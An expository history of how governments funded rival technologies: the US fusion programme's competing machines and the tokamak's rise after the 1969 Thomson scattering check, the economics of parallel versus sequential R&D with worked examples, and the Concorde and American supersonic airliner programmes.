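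The magnetic mirror also uses a straight tube, but its field is stronger at each end. A particle spiralling into an end slows down and usually turns back. Particles moving almost straight along the tube get through, and collisions keep knocking others onto that path, so a mirror always leaks. Early mirror plasmas also bulged out sideways. In 1961 Mikhail Ioffe, in Moscow, reported stopping this with a field that grew stronger in every direction away from the centre. The leak at the ends remained, and Bishop and colleagues thought it left much less margin for a useful reactor than a ring did.

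Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm proposed the tokamak in the Soviet Union in 1950. It is a ring-shaped device with a strong magnetic field from outside coils and a current running through the plasma. The current heats the plasma, and its field supplies the twist in the magnetic field lines. Connor and Windsor (2011) explain in *Derek Robinson*, a memoir of the British fusion physicist, that the strong outside field makes a tokamak more stable than a pinch like ZETA. In the early Soviet versions, the plasma wore away the ceramic walls, and the debris kept the plasma below about 350,000 degrees. The other drawback was that a transformer could drive the current only in pulses.

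Spitzer had thought of the same arrangement by January 1952 but rejected it in one paragraph because the current could not be steady and would probably set off oscillations. In 1956 Stix and a colleague rearranged one of Princeton's stellarators into a flat racetrack, ran a strong current through the plasma, and reported ions at more than a million degrees. Stix later called this America's first tokamak, but Princeton carried on with stellarators.

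### How the AEC divided its money

The AEC ran a secret fusion programme, Project Sherwood. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A History of Igniting Innovation*, the original estimate was that about $1 million a year for three or four years would show whether a magnetic field could confine a hot plasma. GAO audited the programme in 1972 and put its cost from 1951 to June 1972 at $448.7 million, of which about $349 million was spent before July 1969. Getting an encouraging answer to the original question therefore cost roughly a hundred times the estimate. The money also paid for rival machines and a good deal of basic physics, but nobody in 1951 knew how many ways a plasma could escape.

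Princeton had also produced a paper reactor of the kind Rickover complained about. In 1954, when its only working stellarator fitted on a table, Spitzer and engineers from General Electric and Westinghouse assumed that the plasma would stay confined and designed a power station 165 metres around, with 20,000 tons of magnet coils.

Each laboratory's design depended largely on its staff and equipment. Princeton had Spitzer, and at Livermore in California, the first fusion group formed around Richard Post, who had written to the future director with an idea after hearing him lecture. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* says the group tried several methods before settling on mirrors. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, turned machines left over from separating uranium during the war into a mirror experiment.

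The audit gives a breakdown of operating money from 1967, in years ending in June.

| | Main designs | 1967 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Mirrors | $6.8 million (30%) | $7.5 million (24%) |
| Princeton | Stellarators, then tokamaks | $6.3 million (28%) | $8.0 million (26%) |
| Oak Ridge | Mirrors, then tokamaks | $4.7 million (21%) | $5.8 million (19%) |
| Los Alamos | Pinches | $2.4 million (11%) | $4.7 million (15%) |
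| Universities and others | Various | $2.2 million (10%) | $5.0 million (16%) |

### A portfolio or a truce

On paper, this was parallel funding. A panel of outside scientists that visited all four laboratories in 1965 called the programme "well proportioned" and found little duplication. The panel thought physicists needed to study plasma under many different conditions because it behaved so unpredictably. The AEC had given up on at least one approach, the ring-shaped pinch, after both experiments and theory went against it.

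Other evidence suggests a truce between laboratories. In 1962 the AEC's General Advisory Committee recommended that Princeton close Model C unless it reached roughly 10 million degrees, at a useful pressure, within three years. The committee also recommended that the AEC drop Astron, a Livermore design that used a layer of fast electrons to help hold the plasma, and stop building 2X, a large mirror machine at Livermore. By 1969 Model C's average ion temperature had reached only about 5 million degrees, but Princeton had kept it running. Livermore was still improving Astron in 1970 and finished an upgrade of 2X in 1971.

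These decisions may not have been mistakes. The 1965 panel was impressed by Astron and thought Model C the best machine in the world for studying closed rings, although it saw little future for 2X. But the AEC had received clear advice on what to stop, and the machines kept running. The AEC ended some designs without ending any laboratory's fusion work. Los Alamos moved from one kind of pinch to another, and all four laboratories were still receiving money in 1972.

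In 1966 the AEC told Congress that poor coordination between the laboratories had hampered the whole effort. It set up a standing committee to advise on priorities and new machines. Apart from the chairman, the members were the heads of the four laboratory programmes and an equal number of outside scientists. The AEC also began requiring its approval for any new device or modification expected to cost $500,000 or more.

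It never put this rule in writing, and the auditors found that the laboratories understood it differently. Princeton took it literally. Livermore believed it could build anything that fitted within its normal budget and did not change the direction of its research. It therefore modified Astron twice and 2X once, for a total of $3.1 million, without submitting a proposal.

The levitron, a ring-shaped experiment at Livermore with a superconducting magnet, shows how weak the AEC's control was. In April 1967 Livermore proposed to build it for $1,184,000. Princeton proposed a similar machine at about the same time, and that September the committee unanimously chose Princeton's and declined to approve Livermore's. Livermore then redesigned the levitron and estimated the new cost at about $477,000. Its officials told the auditors that they had wanted to remove a feature the reviewers disliked and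 to bring the cost below $500,000, so that Livermore could make the decision itself.

Amasa Bishop, who ran the AEC's fusion programme, wrote to the committee that the new machine was very close in size to the one it had turned down. When the committee met in December 1968, every member except those from Livermore and Princeton expressed concern about building both. Bishop asked the two laboratories to consider the needs of the whole programme and promised to accept their judgement. Livermore went ahead, and the levitron cost about $850,000. Princeton's member had the most obvious reason to object to a rival machine, so his silence looks more like the two laboratories tolerating each other's projects than like planning.

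GAO reviewed how the AEC approved machines and did not judge the research, so the levitron may have been a good experiment. But the audit shows that the AEC could not reliably enforce a choice between two similar devices, so it was probably not managing a balance among four designs. The arrangement still kept experienced teams and large power supplies in several places, which helped when the best results came from a design that none of the four laboratories was working on.

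### The Soviet machine that nearly became a stellarator

The Soviet programme had also come close to dropping the tokamak. In the early 1950s its leaders put most of their effort into pinches, and only a small group kept working on Sakharov and Tamm's idea. According to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001), Spitzer's stellarator drew the most attention at a 1958 conference in Geneva, and Igor Kurchatov, who directed the institute in Moscow, then pressed the tokamak group to switch to stellarators instead of finishing its new machine, T-3.

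The group's leader asked two theorists, one of them Vitaly Shafranov, to compare the designs. They saved T-3 by arguing that a tokamak had a wider tube than a stellarator of the same length, so the walls would disturb the plasma less, and that it could carry more current, which was the only way they had of heating the plasma.

At a 1965 conference, Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet programme, reported that tokamaks held plasma almost ten times as long as Bohm's pattern predicted. Spitzer reviewed the experiments at the same conference and concluded that a factor of ten did not yet prove the pattern wrong. At a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk, the Soviet team reported electron temperatures of nearly 1,000 electronvolts, about 12 million degrees, in the T-3 tokamak.

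Many Western physicists doubted the temperature the Soviet scientists reported. The Soviet scientists had worked it out indirectly, partly from the plasma's effect on the surrounding magnetic field, and a small number of very fast electrons could have misled them. After ZETA, physicists were also wary of record temperatures.

### A laser in Moscow

British physicists at the Culham laboratory had developed a more direct method, called Thomson scattering. They fired a powerful laser pulse into the plasma and collected the tiny fraction of light that the electrons scattered. An electron moving towards or away from the detector shifts the wavelength of the light it scatters, just as a siren's pitch changes when it moves. Hotter electrons move faster, so they spread the laser's single colour over a wider band, whose width grows with the square root of the temperature. For light collected at right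 angles to the beam, the typical shift is about 2% of the wavelength at 1 million degrees and about 6% at 12 million. The amount of scattered light shows how many electrons there are.

The method measures the temperature of the ordinary electrons at a chosen place, so a few very fast ones cannot be mistaken for a hot plasma. Its drawback is that the scattered light is extremely faint. Derek Robinson and colleagues had already used it successfully on ZETA, where it gave about 2 million degrees and agreed with an earlier microwave measurement.

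In 1967 Artsimovich invited Culham to check the Soviet figures. The British accepted after the Novosibirsk conference, although Soviet troops had just invaded Czechoslovakia. Robinson was already working in Moscow when Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock and Mike Forrest joined him in 1969, and the team brought about five tons of equipment. *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*, an article from the international fusion project ITER that draws on Forrest's memoir, describes how generators shook the floor under the laser because the sand beneath the concrete had sunk. The breakthrough came on 22 July 1969, when Robinson recorded an electron temperature of 1,000 electronvolts.

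The results appeared in November as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969). The temperatures ranged from about 1 million to 12 million degrees and agreed with other methods wherever the team could compare them directly. They also supported the claim about confinement, because physicists estimate how long a plasma keeps its heat by dividing the heat in it, which depends on its temperature, by the power going in.

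T-3 was still far from a reactor. Its electrons were at about a tenth of the temperature a reactor's fuel needs, and its density was between a tenth and a third of the AEC's 100 trillion. Its temperature is not strictly comparable with Model C's 5 million degrees, because the laser measured T-3's electrons and the Princeton figure was an average for ions. The larger difference was that T-3, unlike Model C, did not follow Bohm's pattern.

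### Princeton changes its machine

The Americans had become interested in tokamaks before the laser team succeeded. Artsimovich visited the United States earlier in 1969 and described the T-3 results. By 1 July, *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (Physics Today, 1969) was reporting tokamak proposals from Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT, the University of Texas and the company Gulf General Atomic. The laser measurement then made it much easier to defend spending money on tokamaks and much harder to defend Model C.

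Princeton's resistance seems to have come mostly from doubt about the evidence. Spitzer had rejected the idea in 1952 and questioned the Soviet results in 1965. Wolfgang Stodiek, an expert in X-ray measurements, was among those who doubted the 1968 figures, but then helped lead the conversion of Model C. The laboratory had proposed its own tokamak three weeks before Robinson wrote his note.

Princeton stopped using Model C as a stellarator in 1969 and rebuilt it as the Symmetric Tokamak, which started up in 1970. The project took eight months from proposal to first plasma, according to a paper by the team listed in Fusion Energy Base's *ST*. The 1972 audit lists a $766,000 stellarator modification at Princeton, which was probably this one. That is about 2% of what the AEC spent on fusion in the year to June 1970. The AEC told the auditors that the new machine had confined a plasma near fusion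 temperatures, and that if larger plasmas behaved the same way, they would stay confined long enough for a practical reactor.

### Why the measurement settled the argument

The Soviet scientists and the sceptics had both in effect accepted the test before anyone knew the result. The Soviet scientists had asked for the check and given outsiders access to their machine, so they could hardly have disowned a bad result. The sceptics had no reason to distrust the method, which had already produced an unflattering temperature for ZETA. The British team wanted to show off its laser, but it had no tokamak to defend. Culham's main machine had been a pinch, so the result favoured a competing design.

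The test was also cheap, because the Soviet Union had already built the machine. Princeton, at least, could copy it cheaply too, because it had magnets, power supplies and a team that knew how to use them. Anyone who still doubted the British measurement could wait a few months for an American result. If trying a tokamak had required a new laboratory, doubters would have had much more reason to ask for further proof.

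It also helped that the question was narrow. The laser could show how hot the electrons in T-3 were, but not what a tokamak power station would cost. It didn't rule out mirrors either, and Livermore went on building them. Oak Ridge, which had ended its main mirror project in 1969, finished its first tokamak in 1971 for about $2.2 million. The AEC called that tokamak the most important single experiment in the American programme, well before tokamaks took most of the much larger budgets of the later 1970s.

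Princeton's laboratory gave up Model C, its main stellarator, without knowing for certain why it leaked plasma. The laboratory's physicists had suspected small faults in the magnetic field, but careful tests showed that these could not account for the losses. Groups in Japan and Germany later built the largest stellarators.

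## How many rival designs to pay for: the economics, 1955 to 1990

In the 1950s the RAND Corporation advised the US Air Force on research and development, and it had to rely on other people's forecasts of what new weapons would cost. Its economists began checking those forecasts against actual costs, then asked how many rival designs a funder should pay for. Other economists worked on that question for the next thirty years.

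### What RAND found in weapons projects

Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared the earliest and latest estimates of production cost for 22 military aircraft and missiles. Adjusted for inflation and changes in the number ordered, the latest estimate averaged 2.4 or 3.2 times the earliest, depending on which of two analysts made the adjustments. For ten of the projects, they also had forecasts of the date of entry into service, which were on average two years too early.

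The errors grew with the size of the technical advance. Estimates rose by about a third where engineers judged the advance small, and to between 3.4 and 5 times the original where they judged it large. Contractors had a reason to bid low because the government usually reimbursed their costs. Officers also had a reason to favor low estimates, since they wanted their projects approved. Marshall and Meckling thought a funder could correct for the average optimism but not for how widely the errors varied around it.

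Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, studied how the projects changed as they were developed. Of six recent fighters, four got a different engine from the one planned and three got different electronics. Only one kept both the technology and the role the Air Force had intended. Klein contrasted this with building a bridge, where engineers mostly apply what they already know.

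For Klein, the choice between funding one design and several depended on the cost of learning whether a design would work. If a funder could learn whether a $100 million project would work only by spending the whole $100 million, it might as well pick the design with the lowest expected cost. But if the first $15 million or $20 million removed much of the doubt, the funder could start several designs and drop the poor ones. RAND's case studies mostly supported the second possibility. A trial model of a jet engine, costing $5 million to $15 million, allowed much better forecasts than a design study did. Klein thought expert committees were a poor substitute for this early development work. He had read dozens of their reports and found that the committees mainly concluded that the important questions would stay open until development had gone further.

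Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, had already advised starting with a wide range of options and narrowing it as development proceeds. Brady, Davies and Nightingale (2012), in *Dealing with uncertainty in complex projects*, note that the 1958 article remained obscure for a long time. Government buyers do not seem to have followed its advice consistently. In 1972 the Commission on Government Procurement, which reviewed federal buying, complained that officials were designing weapons by committee and setting up a "one-horse race" on combinations of features that were often untested.

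### Nelson's arithmetic

Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, turned the advice into a calculation. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a funder needs one aircraft, and each available design will cost either 100 or 200 to build, with equal odds. Knowing the cost of one design doesn't help predict the cost of another. A prototype costs 10 and shows whether its design will cost 100 or 200. The funder pays for some number of prototypes at once and then builds the cheapest design. Even a funder that backs only one design has to pay for its prototype.

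| Designs tested | Chance that all are expensive | Expected building cost | Total, prototypes at 10 | Total, prototypes at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 150 | 160 | 180 |
| 2 | 25% | 125 | 145 | 185 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 112.5 | 142.5 | 202.5 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 106.25 | 146.25 | 226.25 |

The second prototype saves 25 on average, the third another 12.5 and the fourth another 6.25. If each costs 10, the funder should stop at three. If each costs 30, even the second costs more than it saves, so the funder should back one design.

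The gap between a good design and a bad one matters as much as the price of a prototype. If an expensive design costs 400 instead of 200, every saving triples and the funder should test four designs. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) similarly concluded that parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

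Testing several designs at once also saves time. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through the fighter example that Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, it is $88 million and about 51 months. A third raises the expected cost to about $91 million but saves another four months, so three is the best number if the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved.

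### When an extra design buys little

These savings depend on the designs failing for different reasons. Suppose that every aircraft uses the same new engine, and that the engine determines whether they all cost 100 or 200. A second prototype then saves nothing and raises the expected total from 160 to 170. If it is uncertain whether two designs depend on the same component in this way, the second prototype is worth its cost of 10 as long as the probability that they do is below 60%. If the funder instead knows that exactly one of two approaches is right, testing both lowers the total to 120.

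The leak in Princeton's Model C might have been a shared flaw of this kind, in which case building more kinds of ring would not have helped. The atomic bomb project was luckier in its choice of rivals. In May 1942 American officials backed five ways of making bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but engineers could not make it work, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. The other favourite, gaseous diffusion, helped make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A funder that picked a single favourite in 1941 could easily have picked the centrifuge.

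Scherer's main objection to Nelson is that a funder can also test designs one after another. In the round-number example, a funder that tests up to three designs in turn, and stops at the first cheap one, expects to pay 130 instead of 142.5, but needs an average of 1.75 rounds of testing instead of one. If a round takes a year, testing all three at once is better only if a year's delay costs more than about 17.

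A mixture of simultaneous and successive trials often works best. Scherer calculated the most profitable plan for a search in which each trial has a 1% chance of success, as in the early stages of looking for a drug. Splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third and fourth round added little profit.

Running rival projects has drawbacks besides the expense. In a comment published with Klein's paper, Scherer pointed out that rival projects divide a small supply of first-rate engineers. They can also produce options faster than managers can choose between them. A contractor that thinks it will probably lose may put its best people on something else.

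In the same comment, Scherer thought that early tests quickly show whether a design works and how well it performs, but that cost forecasts improve only gradually. Reliability and running costs stay uncertain until late in development, so a prototype might give the wrong answer about cost. If the result is right only three times in four, each extra prototype in the round-number example saves half as much. The best number of prototypes falls from three to two, and the second reduces the expected total by only 2.5.

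The two economists also disagreed about why projects overran. Scherer guessed that less than 30% of the cost and time overruns came from technical trouble that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. He blamed the rest on low bids, changed plans, shortages of money and slow decisions. Klein wanted more evidence and replied that the right decision usually looks obvious afterwards. If Scherer was right, funders could replace some prototypes with more honest planning. A later RAND study of aircraft programmes found that a prototype phase need not make development much longer or more expensive. Drezner (1992) concluded in *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development* that programmes differed too much for any general test of when to build a prototype.

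### Which design to test first

A funder that tests designs in turn has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, showed that it can do so by calculating one number for each design, called the reservation price or index. The index z is the solution of

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of the test, X is the uncertain payoff and E means the average over the possible outcomes. Imagine that the funder already has something worth z. Testing a new design helps only if its payoff turns out higher than z, and the right-hand side is the average size of that improvement. The index is therefore the value in hand at which the test would only just be worth its cost. The funder should test the design with the highest index first and stop once it has found a payoff higher than every remaining index.

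Suppose one test costs 10 and pays 100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Its index z satisfies 10 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so z is 50. Another test also costs 10 but is certain to pay 55, so its index is 45. Under the rule, the funder runs the risky test first, even though on its own it is worth only 10 on average and the certain test is worth 45. If the risky test succeeds, the funder has 100 and stops. If it fails, the funder pays another 10 and collects 55, a net gain of 45. The average result is −10 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 46.

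Starting with the sure thing yields 45. The funder then has 55, and a one-in-five chance of raising that to 100 is worth only 9, less than the test costs.

The long shot goes first because success would make the other test unnecessary. The index also does not depend on how bad the failures are, since the funder can always fall back on something else. But the order makes little difference in this example or in Weitzman's own, where a slow, expensive process with a 20% chance of a big success should come before a cheap, quick one with good average savings. The better order raises the expected value from 55.9 to 56.3.

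The rule fails easily, as Weitzman explained. A funder that can afford only one test should take the sure thing. The rule also does not cover parallel funding, where two designs are tested at the same time, or staged funding, where a test can be abandoned halfway if it is going badly. It also requires independent payoffs. When payoffs are related, Weitzman thought it plausible that a funder should start with a design whose result would reveal a lot about the others, although the exact order is difficult to work out. If all the aircraft depend on one new engine, for instance, testing the engine first could save the cost of several prototypes.

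### Why competing firms may back similar designs

Nelson and Weitzman considered a single funder. When firms choose designs for themselves, each wants to be the one that succeeds, but the public only needs one of them to succeed.

In a simple example, two firms each choose between two approaches that cost the same. The popular approach works with probability 0.5 and the unusual one with probability 0.3, independently. Success is worth 100 to the public and to a sole winner, while two winners share the 100. Firms that choose the same approach succeed or fail together.

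If both firms take the popular approach, each expects 25. A firm that switches to the unusual approach expects only 22.5, so neither switches. If one did, its rival would gain 17.5, the chance that at least one approach works would rise from 50% to 65%, and the expected public benefit would rise from 50 to 65.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, proved more general versions of this result, again for two firms, and concluded tentatively that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. They fixed the number of firms in advance, so they did not show that markets back too few projects. They also found that firms in a winner-takes-all race may spend too much and take too many risks. They left open whether markets invest too much or too little in research overall.

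Markets may back too few designs because inventors rarely keep the whole benefit of what they invent. In the round-number example, the second prototype costs 10 and saves 25. A firm that could keep only a third of the savings would value it at about 8, so it would test one design instead of three. Scherer makes the same point in general terms, but adds that competition to be first may bring the number of projects closer to what the public would want.

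### Lock-in and its critics

Sometimes a design wins without a downselect, because early customers happened to choose it and each sale made it more attractive to the next buyer. A product may get cheaper as its makers gain experience, or more useful as more people own it. *Path Dependence*, a survey on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of track gauge, which is more useful to a railway if its neighbours use the same one.

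W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer, modelled competition between technologies in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued it, the idea was so unorthodox that the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to publish. It appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

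*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes customers who arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Each customer is equally likely to be one of two types. Suppose the first type gets 10 from A and 6 from B, the second type gets the reverse, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. At first, customers buy what they naturally prefer, and the lead goes up and down at random. But once either technology is ahead by 5 buyers, it becomes the better choice even for customers who naturally prefer the other. Everyone then buys it, and its lead keeps growing. This is certain to happen, after 25 customers on average, but nobody can predict which technology will win.

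The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose all customers are alike and choose between technologies A and B. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every buyer, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each customer picks A because it is worth more at the time, so B never improves. After ten customers A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if the same people had bought it.

Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo lock-in. In the first example, when B is ahead by 5, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per customer brings those who prefer A back to it. When B is ahead by 50, the subsidy must be more than 46 per customer. Helping a trailing design is therefore much cheaper early on, when it is also hardest to know whether the design deserves help.

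Robin Cowan's 1990 article *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* applied this model to nuclear power. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominate the market, although Cowan reported that many people considered other designs better. The US Navy under Rickover had developed light-water reactors heavily for submarines, so they had a long head start when a market for civilian power plants appeared. They were entrenched by the time gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors were ready to compete.

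Light water's head start is well documented, but the claim that it was inferior is much harder to establish. Britain built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built heavy-water ones, but both designs received far less money and were built in far smaller numbers than light-water reactors.

The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought that stories of lock-in were often factually wrong. IIASA's account of Arthur's work gives two well-known examples, the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, which beat a supposedly better format called Beta. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak. Some of it came from tests in which the rival keyboard's inventor, August Dvorak, seems to have been involved, and a more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They later pointed out that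 VHS tapes played for longer, which buyers had good reason to want.

In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that economists used the term "lock-in" too loosely. They noted that history can decide between two equally good designs without harming anyone, and that people can choose a design that nobody could have known would prove inferior. In their view, lock-in was a market failure only if people knew of a better option that was worth the cost of switching and still did not take it. They expected this to be rare, because somebody could usually make money by organising the switch. For example, the owner of the better technology could sell it cheaply at first.

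By that standard, light water is at most a choice that looks wrong in hindsight, since nobody had reliable costs for any large reactor in the early 1950s. The criticism matters less to a funder that is still deciding. When nobody can yet know which design is better, the funder may want to keep a second one going until somebody does.

### When experts disagree about the odds

Nelson, Weitzman and Scherer all assumed that the funder has a single set of odds. When experts disagree deeply about the technology, no such set exists, and averaging their odds can give the wrong answer.

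In the earlier example, an aircraft costs either 100 or 200 and each prototype costs 10. One expert thinks each design has a 90% chance of being cheap, and another thinks the chance is 10%. Both would test only one design, the optimist because it will probably be cheap and the pessimist because a second is unlikely to be any better. A funder that averaged their estimates would get 50% and test three designs, expecting a total cost of 142.5.

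But if one of the experts is right and the funder cannot tell which, the average total is 166.5 with three prototypes and 160 with one. The calculation that gave 142.5 treats the designs as independent, but they are not independent from the funder's point of view. If the pessimist is right about one design, the pessimist is right about all of them, so the disagreement acts like a shared flaw.

The funder does better by testing one design and waiting for the result before deciding whether to test another. If the first is expensive, the chance that the pessimist is right rises from 50% to 90%. A second design then has an 18% chance of saving 100, which still justifies spending another 10. The expected total cost of this plan is 156. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extended Weitzman's rule to searchers who learn in this way, and found that an index still gives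 the best search order for many ways of learning.

That still requires the funder to know how much to trust each expert at the start, and the experts to agree on what a result would mean. An optimist who blames a prototype's high cost on bad workmanship has no reason to revise the odds. The funder also needs a complete list of designs, which it may not have. In 1965, for example, a calculation that covered only the AEC's fusion designs would have left out the tokamak.

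## Supersonic airliners, 1956 to 1976: two public bets on cost

In the 1950s fighters and bombers began to fly faster than sound, and many engineers expected airliners to follow. Britain set up a committee in November 1956 to study the idea. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde together, and in 1963 the United States started a rival programme. Both programmes ran mostly on public money, because aircraft makers would not risk enough of their own. The American aircraft never flew, and Concorde carried passengers for 27 years without earning back its development cost.

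### Why speed costs so much

An aircraft flying slower than sound sends pressure waves ahead of it, which start moving the air out of its way. Above the speed of sound, about 660 miles an hour at the heights where airliners cruise, the aircraft outruns those waves. The air piles up into shock waves, which add drag and reach the ground as a sonic boom. Mach numbers are multiples of the speed of sound, so Mach 2 is twice as fast as sound.

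A subsonic jet of the 1960s produced about 18 pounds of lift for each pound of drag, while Concorde at cruising speed produced about 7. A standard formula shows what this does to fuel use:

distance = (speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ fuel rate) × ln(weight at the start ÷ weight at the end)

The fuel rate is the pounds of fuel an engine burns per hour for each pound of thrust, about 0.8 for the subsonic jet and 1.2 for Concorde. The part in brackets comes to about 12,400 miles for a subsonic jet at 550 miles an hour and 7,900 miles for Concorde at 1,350. On a 3,600-mile Atlantic crossing, the subsonic jet burns about 25% of its starting weight and Concorde about 37%. Adding the other items gives a rough budget for every 100 tons at take-off.

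| | Subsonic jet | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for cruising | 25 | 37 |
| Fuel for climbing and reserves | 8 | 15 |
| The aircraft itself | 45 | 42 |
| Passengers and cargo | 22 | 6 |

Concorde burned five or six times as much fuel per passenger as the subsonic jet. It also had almost no room for error in its weight, because the payload of passengers and cargo is limited to what is left after structure and fuel. One extra ton of structure would cut Concorde's payload by a sixth, but the subsonic jet's by less than a twentieth.

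Speed also heats the aircraft's skin. Aluminium stays strong enough up to a little over Mach 2, but at Mach 2.7 the surface reaches about 260 °C and designers need titanium or special steel. Titanium is hard to shape, weld and drill. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) cites 1957 prices of about $30,000 a ton for titanium products and little more than $2,000 a ton for one of the new steels.

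The remaining problem is that a supersonic airliner has to fly at both low and high speeds, while a given wing or engine design suits only one range. A long, fairly straight wing lifts well at take-off but creates a lot of drag above the speed of sound, where a thin, swept-back wing works better. Wide engines with large fans are quiet and economical at low speeds, but narrow jets are better at high speeds.

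Supporters countered that a faster aircraft could make more trips and so do more work. In 1959 Robert Six, the president of Continental Airlines, told stockholders that a supersonic airliner would cost about two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet and be more than three times as productive, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. The argument held only if airlines could fill the aircraft and keep it in the air, and if subsonic jets did not get cheaper to run in the meantime.

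### Concorde and the treaty

In 1959 the British committee recommended a long-range aircraft for the Atlantic, with a speed of up to about Mach 2, and a smaller one for Mach 1.2. It thought Mach 3 was possible but risky, because that speed would require titanium. It estimated that the larger aircraft would cost $210 million to $270 million to develop and that airlines might buy 150 to 500. The committee wanted work to start quickly, before another country captured the market.

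British researchers chose a slender delta, a narrow triangular wing with a fixed shape. At low speeds the aircraft flies with its nose high, and two whirlpools of air form above the wing and add lift. Engineers tested the effect on a small research aircraft, but could not be sure it would work on an airliner until one flew.

Britain looked for a partner to share the cost. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, explains that American officials wanted a bigger step than Mach 2, so that their aircraft would have a clear advantage in speed and size. France was already working on a design much like Britain's. In November 1962 the two governments signed a treaty to develop a supersonic airliner together and split the work and cost equally.

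The treaty had no exit clause. British ministers had wanted a firm commitment because they feared that France might withdraw, but in 1964 Britain's new Labour government wanted to cancel Concorde. Its lawyers warned that France could sue in the International Court in The Hague, and that losing might cost Britain hundreds of millions, and Britain stayed in. Unlike staged funding, the treaty gave neither government a way to stop in response to what it learned about costs.

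The first official estimate for developing Concorde was £150 million to £170 million. By 1973 the estimate was about five times as high, and development eventually cost about £1.1 billion. British prices rose by about three-quarters between 1962 and 1973, so inflation explains part of the increase but not most of it. The two governments dropped the smaller aircraft in 1964, after considerable design work. The larger one grew heavier, and the makers turned to more expensive materials and methods to save weight. They also built a production line in each country. The prototype's wing had the wrong shape, so engineers redesigned it for the production aircraft. Flight testing took more than 5,000 hours, over three times as long as for the Boeing 747.

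Airlines took out options on more than a hundred Concordes, but could give them up at little cost. Pan American and TWA did so in January 1973, months before the oil crisis. The British and French state airlines ordered nine between them, at prices well below the cost of building them, and later took the last five for token sums. The maker had once forecast sales of 200 to 250, but only fourteen aircraft entered service.

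British Airways had expected to fly each Concorde for 7.5 hours a day but managed only 2.6 in the early years. The purchase price per hour flown was therefore almost three times as high as planned. The same problem decided the outcome for plant B in the power-plant example.

### Kennedy's programme

In the early 1960s, American manufacturers were not asking for a supersonic programme, and airlines were still paying for their first jets. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), used Concorde, the European project, to win over President John F. Kennedy. According to Horwitch's history of the American programme, Halaby warned that a successful Concorde could eliminate 50,000 American jobs, and that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft.

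On 4 June 1963 Pan American announced options on six Concordes. Kennedy announced an American programme the next day. A memorandum written for Kennedy two days before his speech, quoted by Gizmodo, listed the sonic boom and the difficulty of getting costs down to a competitive level as the two biggest risks, and described them as worth taking.

Kennedy told Congress that the aircraft would need no more than $1 billion over six years and that the government would pay at most $750 million. Manufacturers would cover the remaining 25%. Halaby saw cost-sharing as a way to discourage loose spending. It also tested the companies' confidence in the project. Within two weeks, Bugos reports, General Electric, North American Aviation, Pratt & Whitney and Curtiss-Wright had told the FAA that they did not think they could take part on those terms.

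The companies argued that the development cost exceeded the combined net worth of the divisions that would do the work. Opponents replied that a sound project should be able to find private investors. Both arguments had some merit. A company can reasonably turn down a project that might bankrupt it, even if the odds are good. But Boeing paid for the 747's development itself, at great risk, while resisting paying a quarter of the supersonic airliner's development cost.

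Kennedy also asked for an outside review. Eugene Black, a former head of the World Bank, and Stanley Osborne, an investment banker, reported in December 1963, a month after Kennedy's death. They thought 25% was an unreasonable burden on the manufacturers and suggested 10%, with more government help for overruns. They also advised against racing Concorde and wanted a new temporary agency to take over the programme from the FAA. The FAA rejected the report, but by the end of 1966 the government had agreed to pay 90% and applied that share to work already under way.

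President Lyndon Johnson put Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, in charge of an advisory committee on the programme. McNamara doubted that a supersonic airliner could ever make money. He also knew that Lockheed's secret supersonic spy plane was late and had constant trouble at high speed, so he kept putting off the decision to build a prototype while the designers continued their work. The delay gave the government more time to learn about the rival designs, but the price per aircraft rose from $10–15 million in 1963 to $37 million by the time the FAA chose a winner.

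### Swing wing against double delta

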